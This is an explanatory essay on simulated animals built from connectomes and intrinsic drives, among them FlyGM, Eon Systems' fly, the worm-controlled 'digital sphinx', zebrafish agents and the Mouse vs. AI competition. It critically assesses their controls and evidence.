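Task performance is still a weak guide to some details. One subtype of T4 prefers upward motion in real flies and in one group of the 50 models, but it preferred downward motion in another group. The correct group's average error on the task was less than 0.4% lower, at 5.297 against 5.316. Researchers therefore need some recordings to tell which solution the fly uses.

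Lappalainen and colleagues also tested why wiring constrains a network. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies with the same connections to recover the connection strengths. The correlation between the copies' activity and the originals' was 0.85 when the originals had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. A sparse network has fewer ways to do the task, so training is more likely to find the original one. This helps in modelling real brains, which are very sparse.

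### Using the visual network to follow another fly

This network later became part of a simulated fly. In *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) gave their fly body two cameras and converted the images to 721 points per eye to imitate a fly's compound eye. In one demonstration, a fly had to follow another that was walking in a circle. The trained visual network processed the follower's camera images, and a detector used the activity of 34 cell types to locate the leader. A hand-designed rule then turned the leader's position into a steering signal for a walking controller made of six linked oscillators, one per leg, with corrections for when a leg gets stuck.

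The fly followed its leader on flat ground. On rough ground, it could follow only when another small network moved its neck to steady its head. The researchers ran 11 trials with this stabilisation and 11 without.

The demonstration shows that a connectome-based network can work inside a closed loop, but not that following needs a fly's wiring. The same fly body also tracked a moving black ball without a connectome, using software that computed where the ball's centre fell on each eye. Wang-Chen and colleagues present the task as an illustration and don't compare the network with a rewired one.

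### FlyGM, a controller with a fly's wiring

In February 2026, a team at Tsinghua University made that comparison for movement. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* describes FlyGM, a network that uses the wiring of a whole fly brain to control the body model of Vaxenburg and colleagues. Each neuron's state is a list of 32 numbers. At each time step, an encoder compresses everything the body senses into 32 numbers and sends them to all the sensory neurons. Every neuron then adds up its inputs, weighted by synapse count and by whether each input excites or inhibits. A small network shared by all neurons updates each neuron's state, using a few trainable numbers specific to that neuron. For walking, FlyGM runs four such rounds before a decoder turns the state of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

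The team first trained FlyGM to copy an ordinary network that could already walk, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They trained several other networks in the same way:

- A rewired network keeps every neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but shuffles the partners. If A connects to B and C connects to D, a swap makes A connect to D and C to B.
- A random network has only the same total number of neurons and connections.
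- A plain network has four layers of 512 units and more trainable parameters than FlyGM.

The table gives the error, in degrees, in the body's angle during walking. The faster turn is 7 radians per second, a little more than one full rotation per second.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turn, 4 rad/s | Turn, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
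| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Plain | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The paper mainly compares the top row with the last three. This isn't quite fair, because the fly network had realistic connection strengths and some inhibitory connections, while the team gave every connection in the rewired and random networks the same strength. The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, which the paper reports in separate places. There, the fly wiring's errors are still 19% to 37% lower than the rewired network's.

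The trained parts also matter a lot. When the team kept the fly wiring with equal connections but removed the trainable numbers that describe each neuron, the error in the fastest turn rose from 11.00 to 13.23. Shuffling the wiring raised it about as much, to 13.55.

FlyGM is also less like a fly than its wiring suggests. A light-sensing neuron and a smell neuron receive the same 32 numbers from the encoder. The brain map it uses stops at the neck, so the decoder has to replace the nerve cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. The team also treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, whereas other fly models usually treat it as inhibitory. These differences don't invalidate the comparison with rewired networks, which tests whether a fly's wiring is a good network design, but they mean that FlyGM can't show how a fly walks.

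### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, went much further, claiming the first full emulation of a fruit fly's brain. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video on X of a simulated fly that walks towards banana slices, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reposted the announcement, which attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

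Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (10 March 2026) explains how the system works. The team combined existing parts. The brain came from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues, in which simple simulated neurons fire when their input passes a threshold. Experiments had confirmed most of that model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming. The body was NeuroMechFly, and the visual system was the network of Lappalainen and colleagues.

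Every 15 milliseconds, signals from the body activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the activity of a few output neurons steers the body. The neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, another type controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming and feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. Leg movements came from slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers that already imitated walking flies.

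So the brain model selects among behaviours, but it doesn't produce the realistic steps in the video. Eon Systems acknowledged most of this. The company called the visual system's activity "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did, and wrote that the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

Other scientists were critical. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who co-wrote the papers on the visual network and the fly body, said in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu conceded in the same article that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is more accurate, since nobody fitted the model to recordings of a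 particular fly.

### A worm's network in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been working since December 2025 on an experiment that makes the criticism concrete. They posted it two weeks after Eon's announcement, and the journal *eLife* published it with reviews in August. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a fly's body. The worm has 302 neurons, fewer than the 381 motor neurons that control a male fly's legs in one recent connectome model. It has no legs and moves by wriggling. At each moment, the following happens:

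1. The fly body's 148 sensors report the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing.
2. A fixed random mixture of these signals goes to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including neurons that in a worm detect smells or touch.
3. The activity spreads through the worm's network. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, the transmitter sets its sign, and training changes neither.
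4. A trained network compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers, then converts them into torques for the fly's 42 leg actuators.

Brunton and colleagues trained this last part by motion imitation on recordings of real walking flies, using MIMIC-MJX. The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and coordinated legs, but they call the result biologically meaningless because we can learn nothing from it about how worms or flies work.

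The decoder can do this because it doesn't depend on any particular signal from the worm network. Suppose that walking requires a joint to follow the curve cos(θ), where θ advances by 360 degrees with every stride. One worm neuron follows sin(θ), because the stepping legs drive it through the sensors, and another follows the same curve 60 degrees ahead. The decoder can produce the joint's movement by adding −0.58 times the first neuron's signal to 1.15 times the second's. If the worm network were rewired so that the second neuron was only 30 degrees ahead, weights of −1.73 and 2 would produce the same movement. Training finds the right weights in either case, so the wiring hardly matters as long as the neurons' rhythms differ in timing. Real walking takes more than one smooth curve, but the decoder has many more neurons to draw on and can combine them in more complicated ways.

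Engineers have used this method, called reservoir computing, since the early 2000s. They keep the connections of a recurrent network (which form loops) random and fixed, and train only the decoder that reads the network's activity. Brunton and colleagues write that a random network could work as well as the worm's, because all the learning happens in the decoder.

### The control that nobody ran

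*The digital sphinx* does not report a test with a random network. In the published reviews, the first reviewer asked for a control that replaced the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or another simple dynamical system. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory raised the same control in The Transmitter, as a question for anyone who builds such models.

The experiment's main point doesn't depend on this control, because a worm network that makes a fly body walk realistically is enough to show that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. The control is necessary for the further claim that the worm's wiring contributes nothing, which two reviewers doubted. Worms produce rhythms when they wriggle, and walking is also rhythmic, so the decoder may be using a real property of the worm's network. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cycles in the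 worm's neurons to the rhythmic signals from the stepping legs. Feeding the network constant input would show whether it produces any rhythm by itself.

Zhang and colleagues trained a fly to walk with the same framework and no connectome, which is indirect evidence that the decoder doesn't need the worm's network. That network only has to pass on enough information about the body. The short methods section leaves open whether the trained part sees the upcoming frames of the recording, as it normally does in MIMIC-MJX. If so, it could get the rhythm of walking directly from the recordings of real flies, and the worm's network would matter even less.

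One reviewer also pointed out that copying a stretch of walking may be simple, and that the warning applies to any model with many trained parameters, not only to reinforcement learning. Another wondered whether the worm network would fail at something less rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team could have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensors.

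Brunton's warning applies only loosely to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says its engineers set the links between brain and body by hand. If Eon is right, its fly lacks the sphinx's flexible trained decoder between brain and legs, and its walking is realistic because the team started with a controller that could already walk.

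### Do FlyGM and the sphinx conflict?

FlyGM shows that a fly's wiring gives smaller errors than shuffled wiring after the same training. The sphinx shows that a fly body can walk without a fly's wiring. Both can be true if the wiring helps but isn't necessary, which fits FlyGM's finding that the plain network also walks, but less accurately. The sphinx result conflicts with FlyGM's stronger conclusion that the specific wiring of the fly brain is what drives stable walking.

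*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such conclusions. It compared the fly visual network with a random network, first starting both from values already trained on the fly's wiring. After five training steps, the fly network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698, but this advantage disappeared when both started from the same untrained values. The fly network was still slightly less active than the random one, a possible sign of efficiency, but it was no less active than a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of connections.

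Dhiman's test is weak evidence in the other direction. It covers only five and ten steps of training, and its 250,000 rewiring swaps can have moved at most a third of the connections. It also measures how quickly the networks learn, not how well they predict real neurons, so it doesn't undermine Lappalainen and colleagues' main result.

Two studies from autumn 2026 avoid the problem of the trained decoder by not using one. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons each. They fixed the connection strengths at the synapse counts and adjusted only three overall settings, using the same search for every network. For each fly, they also made 30 rewired networks of six kinds, which preserved progressively more of the real structure.

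In the main test, 9 of 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real network for one fly, and 14 of 30 were for the other. But walking also requires opposing leg muscles to alternate, with one relaxing as the other contracts. Guan and colleagues scored this alternation so that 1 is perfect and negative values mean the muscles contract together. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and no rewired network scored above 0.14 for the first fly or 0.08 for the second.

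The researchers could also explain the difference. In the real wiring, a neuron that excites one muscle's motor neurons tends to inhibit the opposing muscle's through an intermediate neuron. When they swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the score fell below zero, while swapping inputs within a muscle group preserved at least 81% of it. However, the model has no body or sensory feedback, and the effect is strongest at the joint between leg and body. In earlier, shorter simulations, part of the advantage also vanished when the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory.

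Minnick and colleagues placed a connectome of 172,433 neurons in a simulated fly body, NeuroMechFly, using the neuron settings from Shiu's brain model. They had the fly search for 32 odour sources across nine arenas, and it reached 95% of them. When they rewired the connections but kept each neuron's connection counts and signs, the fly reached 18%. A random walk reached about 7%.

This result is weaker evidence for the wiring than it looks, because the network has a small part in the task. A hand-written rule decides which way to turn by comparing the smell on the left and right. The network supplies only the strength of the attraction, which was 1.41 in the intact fly and 0.11 in the rewired one. In a simpler arena with three sources, the rewired fly found an average of 0.10 sources, but it found 2.55 when the researchers fixed the attraction at 1.44. The real wiring carries a smell through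 several layers of neurons to produce a useful signal, which shuffled wiring mostly fails to do, but the rule does most of the navigating.

These studies suggest what a better comparison of FlyGM and the sphinx would include:

- The sphinx's training repeated with the worm's network replaced by random networks, by shuffled worm networks, and by a direct link from the sensors to the decoder. If all of them walk equally well, the worm contributes nothing.
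- FlyGM's training repeated with rewired networks in which synapse counts and signs move along with the connections, as in most of Guan and colleagues' controls. This would separate the pattern of wiring from the strengths.
- The worm's wiring in FlyGM's training, next to a shuffled network of the same size. If the worm also beats its shuffled version at controlling a fly, the advantage isn't specific to flies.
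- Several rewired networks of each kind, all starting from equivalent untrained values.
- A score for something that training didn't reward, such as the alternation of opposing muscles.

Even a fly network that passed all of these tests might work differently from a fly. Answering the reviewer's question about how to recognise a meaningless model therefore requires testing the model's parts. Researchers can compare the effect of activating one neuron in the model with the effect of activating the same neuron in a living fly. Activating DNa02 on one side of a walking fly makes it turn towards that side. In Minnick and colleagues' model, activating DNa02 with no background activity turned the simulated fly the wrong way. With some background activity the fly turned the correct way, but only when they activated the neuron on the right. The mistake suggests that the model lacks the ongoing activity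 of a living nervous system. Researchers can't apply this test to the sphinx, because none of its worm neurons corresponds to a neuron in a fly.

### Flies in Doom and Minecraft

In early September 2026, researchers released the full connectome of a male fly, and within days people were connecting it to video games. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) credits the craze to Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, who on 5 September showed a simulated fly in *Minecraft* whose actions depended on activity in the connectome model. Others had it park a car, slice kebab and trade. Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) describes a version by a Coinbase engineer in which each frame of *Doom* stimulates the model's sensory neurons.

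These projects have the same weakness as the sphinx, often in a more extreme form. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for their source code and found that most of the projects he could check don't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the version that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, said that it had trained too heavily on a single track and can't play others. It therefore makes little use of what it sees. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome's own strengths by training, and in those, Mineault writes, the connectome is "beside the point". According to Huxiu, participants also told the public that the games run on a wiring diagram plus human-designed rules, and that no fly's mind is in them.

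Mineault still thinks the new map could be very useful for simulation, because it includes the nerve cord. FlyGM and Eon's fly both used a map of the brain alone, so a trained decoder or a ready-made walking controller had to take the cord's place. With the cord included, a model's signals can follow measured connections all the way to the motor neurons, leaving only the muscles and sensors to be filled in.

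## A simulated zebrafish compared with whole-brain recordings

People chose the goals of the simulated rats and flies described so far, such as matching a recording or finding a treat. But animals also act when nobody has set them a task, and it is hard to tell what drives them. One approach is to train several copies of a simulated animal, each with a different internal drive, and see which copy ends up most like the real one. Researchers then use the recordings only for this comparison, to help them choose between the drives.

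Zebrafish larvae suit this approach because they are transparent, which lets a microscope film almost the whole brain. People also can't really train a zebrafish to do a task for a reward, so the data don't reflect a task that an experimenter imposed, as Hadi (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, an account of a seminar by the neuroscientist Reece Keller.

### Fish that give up

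In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues held a larva's head still in virtual reality and moved stripes beneath it, as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. A larva normally swims forwards to stay in place. In one condition, the fish's attempts to swim controlled the stripes, so it saw itself making progress. In the other, the open-loop condition, the stripes kept drifting whatever the fish did, and the fish alternated between trying to swim and giving up. Researchers call this giving up futility-induced passivity, and it occurs in many other animals.

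Meanwhile, Mu and colleagues filmed calcium activity in roughly 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes. Astrocytes are glial cells, a class of brain cells that don't fire spikes. The recordings suggested that when swimming fails, hindbrain neurons that release noradrenaline become active and slowly raise the calcium in nearby astrocytes. When the calcium reaches a critical level, the astrocytes activate other neurons that suppress swimming, and the fish gives up. The astrocyte signal fades while the fish rests. The team also manipulated the astrocytes directly and found that the fish needed them to give up reliably, so the evidence for this mechanism is more than correlational.

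### A drive that compares two models of the world

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, asked what drive would lead an agent to behave this way. Their simulated fish is a chain of six rigid links with five motorised joints and a cosmetic zebrafish skin. It swims in the physics simulator MuJoCo under simplified fluid forces. The agent receives the positions and speeds of its joints and a 64-by-64-pixel image, which its network reduces to roughly the sharpness of a larva's vision. One recurrent network estimates future reward and another chooses the joint torques.

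The drive they designed, 3M-Progress (Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress), uses two world models, which are networks that predict what the agent will sense next from what it senses now and what it does.

The agent learns the first world model while swimming freely against a simulated current, and the researchers then freeze it. This frozen model, the prior, stands for a fish's expectations about how water normally works. Next, they fix the agent's head and disconnect the stripes from its swimming, as in the open-loop experiment. The agent learns a fresh world model there and receives this reward at each step *t*:

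mismatch: ε(t) = average squared difference between the two models' predictions

running average: m(t) = 0.99 × m(t−1) + 0.01 × ε(t)

reward: r(t) = | m(t) − ε(t) |

(The preprint prints the 0.99 and 0.01 the other way round, probably by mistake, because the average would then lose almost all of its previous value after one step, and Keller and colleagues describe a slow accumulation.) A small penalty for effort is subtracted from the reward.

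When the agent rests, both models predict that the stripes will drift past, so the mismatch is small. When it swims, the prior predicts that the drift will slow down and the new model predicts that nothing will change, so the mismatch is large. Suppose the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and leave out the effort penalty. The next step then earns the following rewards:

| Situation | Running average | Reward for swimming | Reward for resting |
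|---|---|---|---|
| After a long rest | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| After 50 steps of swimming | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| After 100 steps of swimming | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| After 200 steps of swimming | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Swimming earns a high reward at first, but the reward fades as the running average catches up, and eventually resting earns more. During a rest the average falls, so swimming becomes more rewarding again. This cycle depends on the absolute value. Without it, the agent would earn reward only when the mismatch was below its recent average, so swimming would always reduce its reward.

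### Which drives made the agent give up and try again

Keller and colleagues compared 3M-Progress with four drives that engineers already use to make agents explore:

- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards the agent when its world model predicts badly.
- Random Network Distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of a fixed random network, and rewards the agent for sensory input on which the copy is still poor, which is usually unfamiliar input.
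- Disagreement trains three world models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ.
- γ-Progress compares the world model with an older version of itself and rewards the agent for what it has recently learned.

They also tested an agent that only saved energy, one with a bonus for varied actions, and an untrained one.

Only 3M-Progress produced stable switching between swimming and resting, which appeared within 10 million simulation steps. Agents with the other drives changed strategy for a while before settling into either constant swimming or complete passivity. Drives based on learning probably failed to sustain switching because the open-loop world is simple. Once the agent has learned that swimming does nothing, it has little left to discover, so the reward fades. The prior in 3M-Progress never learns this, so swimming keeps producing a mismatch.

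The researchers scored behaviour by correlating the agent's swimming strength with that of 11 real fish around the moments when they stopped or started swimming. 3M-Progress matched best. The other drives' failure is informative because several are popular explanations of curiosity, but this doesn't show that real fish use 3M-Progress. Its designers already knew that fish alternate between swimming and stopping, and they chose the absolute value to encourage periodic switching. They write that its shape and the averaging time determine how long each phase lasts. A timer could also make an agent alternate, though it wouldn't explain why a fish stops only when its swimming is futile.

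The conference version of the paper, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, describes the agent as optimising an intrinsic goal without any behavioural or neural training data. This is accurate about the data, but in the preprint, training the prior did involve an external reward. While learning how water works, the agent earned reward for approaching a target in front of it, and the researchers arranged the task so that it could rest on arrival. They argue that this doesn't matter because only the world model carries over to the next stage, not the swimming behaviour, but the prior still learned from a mixture of swimming and resting that people had chosen.

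### What "nearly all the explainable variance" means

Keller and colleagues then compared the agents' internal activity with the fish's brain activity. They averaged each cell's activity around the moments when the fish switched, did the same for the units in the agent's networks, and matched each real cell to the single unit that correlated with it best. They estimated a noise ceiling of nearly 100% from how well one fish's responses matched another's. The 3M-Progress agent came close to this ceiling for both neurons and astrocytes. According to Hadi, the ICM agent predicted about 60% of the neural variance even though it behaved wrongly. ICM might have seemed a reasonable model of a zebrafish from its neural score alone, which is a good reason to test behaviour as well.

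Keller and colleagues say that their agent passes the NeuroAI Turing test on this dataset. This test is related to the embodied Turing test but is stricter, because a model has to match the animal's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the brain activity in this experiment is very simple. Hadi notes that two principal components, which are patterns that many cells share in different proportions, capture nearly all of the variance. Suppose every cell's activity is a mixture of two unrelated curves, A and B. Each mixture is then like a direction on a compass, with A as north and B as east, and the correlation between two mixtures is the cosine of the angle between them. The agent has several hundred units, but 24 spread evenly around the compass would be enough to put one within 7.5 degrees of every cell, which gives a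 correlation of at least 0.99.

This also means the agent had an advantage over some of the controls. One control used the average activity of each cell type in one fish to predict the cells of another. It had only one curve per cell type, so it couldn't match cells that behaved differently from the average. Another control was a set of equations for the circuit that Mu and colleagues had proposed, with a failure signal, a slow accumulation and a threshold. It scored lower than the agent although it describes the suspected mechanism directly, perhaps because it has only a few signals to compare with the recorded cells.

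A fairer test would use regression to fit each cell's activity with a mix of the signals. If two patterns hold nearly all the variance, a regression on two suitable signals could explain nearly all of it. The failure signal and the slow accumulation from Mu and colleagues' circuit are obvious candidates, and neither requires a simulated fish. The preprint reports no such regression. It includes a more flexible model, a Gaussian process, but the researchers centred it on the average response of each cell type and scored it in the same one-to-one way.

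The preprint gives 11 fish for the behavioural comparison and two for the controls that use real brain activity, but no clear number for the main neural score. The agent was trained without any fish data, but picking the best unit for each cell is also a kind of fitting, and the preprint doesn't describe picking units on some switches and scoring them on others. With short, smooth, averaged curves, the best of several hundred units can correlate well by chance.

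The behavioural and neural scores aren't fully independent. The neural data come from the moments around a switch between swimming and giving up, and an agent that swims constantly never switches. It would therefore be surprising if such an agent matched the activity that builds up before a fish gives up.

The agent's two strongest internal patterns resemble the biology. One follows the noradrenaline neurons, which are active when swimming fails, and the other rises slowly towards the switch, as the astrocytes do. Keller and colleagues explain that a network that predicts the reward has to track the mismatch and its running average, which play the same roles as the neurons and the astrocytes. The resemblance therefore largely follows from the reward formula, which they wrote with the fish's behaviour in mind. The result is better evidence that the circuit could be computing something like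 3M-Progress than that 3M-Progress is the right drive.

New experiments could test the drive more strictly. For example, researchers could let fish live for a while in a virtual world where swimming moves them half as far as usual. If the prior comes from experience, those fish should respond differently when swimming later fails, but they shouldn't if evolution fixed the prior. According to Hadi, Keller thinks the model works either way, so it fits both results unless someone specifies where the prior comes from.

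### Twenty drives in a simulated fly

In October 2026 the same group applied the approach to fruit flies in a paper with the same main title as the zebrafish one, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026). They used recordings from nine flies that each walked on a floating ball in the dark for 30 minutes. An earlier analysis of these recordings had found that activity in a small brain region, the inferior posterior slope, weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

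The agents use the NeuroMechFly body and choose one of seven actions ten times a second: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Ready-made controllers carry out each action using recorded steps and a recorded bout of grooming, so the agents don't learn to move the legs. Kutscher and colleagues trained agents with 20 different drives, giving each 50 million decisions in arenas with smells and obstacles. They then put the agents on a virtual ball in the dark. Nine of the 20 never turned or only turned one way, including ICM, RND, Disagreement and a control agent trained to find a smell.

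The most fly-like drive was DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each episode, the agent receives one of 50 arbitrary labels, called skills. A second network predicts the label from what the agent senses, and the agent's reward is log(probability given to the correct label) + log 50. The reward is 0 when that probability is 1/50, which is chance level, and 3.2 when it is one half. The agent therefore learns to behave in recognisably different ways under different labels.

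The researchers trained a decoder to predict the direction of each turn from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. Its score is the average of its accuracy on left turns and on right turns, so guessing would score 50%. They also tried to predict turns from the fly's speed and rotation during the same period, and from the raw body signals that the agent's network receives.

| | Internal activity | Earlier movement | Raw body signals |
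|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | not applicable |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| γ-Progress | 60.3% | 72.4% | 50.8% |
| Untrained DIAYN | 53.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% |

Never Give Up rewards the agent for situations it hasn't met recently. Its internal activity predicted turns about as well as the real flies' did, while DIAYN's was over 15 percentage points more accurate than the flies'. Kutscher and colleagues still prefer DIAYN, because the ratio between the first two columns is about 1.1 for both DIAYN and the real flies. The last column weakens this argument, because the raw body signals alone predicted DIAYN's turns with 79.1% accuracy, and the network's memory and other processing added only three percentage points.

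A bigger concern is that the decoder may have learned to identify individual flies. One fly made 543 right turns and 27 left turns, while another made 2 right turns and 140 left turns. The researchers pooled the turns of all nine flies and tested the decoder on other turns by the same flies. Based on their published counts, a rule that always predicts "right" for three particular flies and "left" for the other six would correctly predict 48% of the right turns and 78% of the left turns. Its score would be 63%, close to the decoder's 66.5%. DIAYN may have the same problem, since each half-hour run uses one skill and each skill has its own turning tendencies. Testing the decoder on new flies and skills would show how much of its score comes from predicting individual turns.

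DIAYN reproduced how much flies differ from each other. Some of its skills turned mostly left and others mostly right, with a spread similar to that of the nine flies, while an untrained network given the same labels varied much less. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour a population of flies with different fixed habits, because together they explore more. However, the earlier analysis attributed part of the flies' bias to slight differences in how each one was mounted on the ball. DIAYN also turned less often than the real flies, about 6 times a minute compared with about 14.

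The ranking comes from one training run per drive, so part of it could be chance. The 20 drives did not include 3M-Progress, the best drive for the fish, so it hasn't been tested on the fly data. The best drive for the fly hasn't been tested on the fish data either.

### A zebrafish circuit built from known parts

Liu, Loring and colleagues (2025) also simulated a zebrafish, in *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*, but did not study what drives it. They modelled the optomotor response, the reflex that makes a fish swim along with moving scenery so that a current doesn't carry it away. Mu and colleagues' moving stripes trigger the same reflex. Their simulation, simZFish, models the larva's body and eyes, and its network follows circuits that neuroscientists had worked out from behaviour and brain imaging. Because animal data determine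 its structure, simZFish is closer to the connectome-based flies than to Keller and colleagues' agent.

Researchers can freely alter parts of the simulated zebrafish, as they can with the simulated rat. Rewiring a living, complex animal is still almost impossible, as Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision equipped robotic fish* points out. Liu and colleagues changed the optics of the simulated eye and its connections to the brain, and found a reason that the lower rear part of a larva's view has the most influence on the reflex.

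When the researchers showed simZFish unfamiliar visual patterns, some of its neurons responded in ways that nobody had reported in zebrafish. The researchers tested this prediction by imaging the brains of living larvae, found neurons of two such types, and added them to the model. This is stronger evidence than a high correlation with existing recordings, because these responses were unknown when the researchers built the circuit.

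They also tested the circuit on a physical robot. Duke University's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection* describes how the team at EPFL, a Swiss university, built the robot, ZBot, which swam up the Chamberonne River in Switzerland. ZBot is about 80 centimetres long and has two cameras for eyes. In Wevolver's *Roboticists reverse engineer zebrafish navigation*, Auke Ijspeert, who leads the EPFL laboratory, says the work shows that vision alone is in principle enough for a zebrafish to hold its position. He argues that animal experiments can show that a sense is necessary but not that it is sufficient, because nobody can remove every other mechanism from a living fish.

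The river test supports the visual strategy more than the details of the body. The robot is about 200 times longer than a zebrafish larva, which is about 4 millimetres long. At the same speed in body lengths per second, inertia matters about 40,000 times more relative to the water's viscosity for the robot than for the larva. A larva halts almost as soon as it stops swimming, while the robot glides. The circuit worked despite this difference, which is encouraging for engineers, but the robot's success can't confirm that simZFish has the mechanics of a real larva right.

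## Mice and artificial agents on the same foraging task

In most of the cases so far, the researchers who built an agent also chose how to compare it with the animal. Keller's group, for example, wrote the reward for their simulated fish and designed the comparison that it passed. A public competition separates the two jobs, because outsiders build the agents while the organisers keep the test data private. Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) ran one on mouse vision, *Mouse vs. AI*, at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Mice and agents look for the same target in the same virtual scene. The organisers give each agent two scores, one for how well it finds the target when the scene looks unfamiliar, and one for how well its internal activity predicts the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex.

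### One scene for mice and machines

The scene runs in Unity, a video-game engine, and has trees, shrubs, grass, wind and moving shadows. In each trial a grey target appears ahead, up to 30 degrees to the left or right. It is hard to pick out because it is about as bright as its surroundings. The mouse or agent has five seconds to reach it. Targets appear nearby at first, then further away as performance improves, up to 0.77 metres.

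The mouse stands on a styrofoam ball that floats on air, with its head clamped in place and three small screens around it. When it runs, the ball turns, and sensors convert the ball's movement into movement through the scene. Schneider and colleagues restricted the mice's water until they fell to 85% of their normal weight, so that they would work for a few microlitres of water per target.

Mice took about 13 sessions to learn the task. Experts regularly reached the target in more than 70% of trials, over 200 to 300 trials and roughly 20 minutes of running. This rate partly reflects selection, because mice had to reach 70% to count as experts, and Schneider and colleagues kept only the imaging sessions that met the same threshold.

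The agent receives a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels and outputs three numbers that control forward or backward movement, sideways movement and turning. It earns 20 points for reaching the target and loses one for every action, so it learns to get there quickly. Entrants could use any network and any training method, but couldn't train on the neural recordings. They could train their agents in the ordinary scene and in fog. The organisers kept three other visual changes secret, saying only that they had made them with particle effects or image-processing code.

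According to the Mouse vs. AI training guide, the mice trained only in the ordinary scene, so even fog was new to them when they were tested. In that respect, their test was harder than the agents'.

### How the two tracks work

The first track combines an agent's average success rate over all five conditions (ordinary, fog and the three secret ones) with its lowest success rate in any of them:

robustness score = 0.5 × average success rate + 0.5 × lowest success rate

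The worst condition counts both as the lowest rate and as a fifth of the average, so it has 60% of the weight in the score. An agent that succeeds in 98%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 40% of trials in the five conditions has an average of 81.6% but scores only 60.8%. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials in every condition scores 75%.

For the second track, Schneider and colleagues filmed the activity of neurons near the surface of the visual cortex while expert mice did the task. They gave entrants a minute of data from each of three mice, 19,746 neurons in all, to help them choose between models. They kept back nine sessions, about three hours long in total, with more than 50,000 neurons. Scoring an agent then takes four steps:

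1. The organisers replay what the mouse saw through the agent's network, without letting the network learn anything.
2. They reduce the activity of each layer to a fixed number of principal components, so that a wide layer doesn't win merely by having more units.
3. They fit a regression from those components to each neuron's estimated spikes in 100-millisecond bins, and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.
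4. They average the correlations over all neurons, and the agent's score is the average for its best layer.

An agent also had to succeed in more than half of its trials at the full distance to be eligible for this track. At this stage, the network is shown the route that the mouse took, and its own outputs have no effect.

The winning score was about 0.15. The organisers' formula uses the correlation, which must be squared to give the share of a single neuron's variance that the fit explains, so 0.15 corresponds to about 2%. The winning team describe the measure as R², which would make it 15%.

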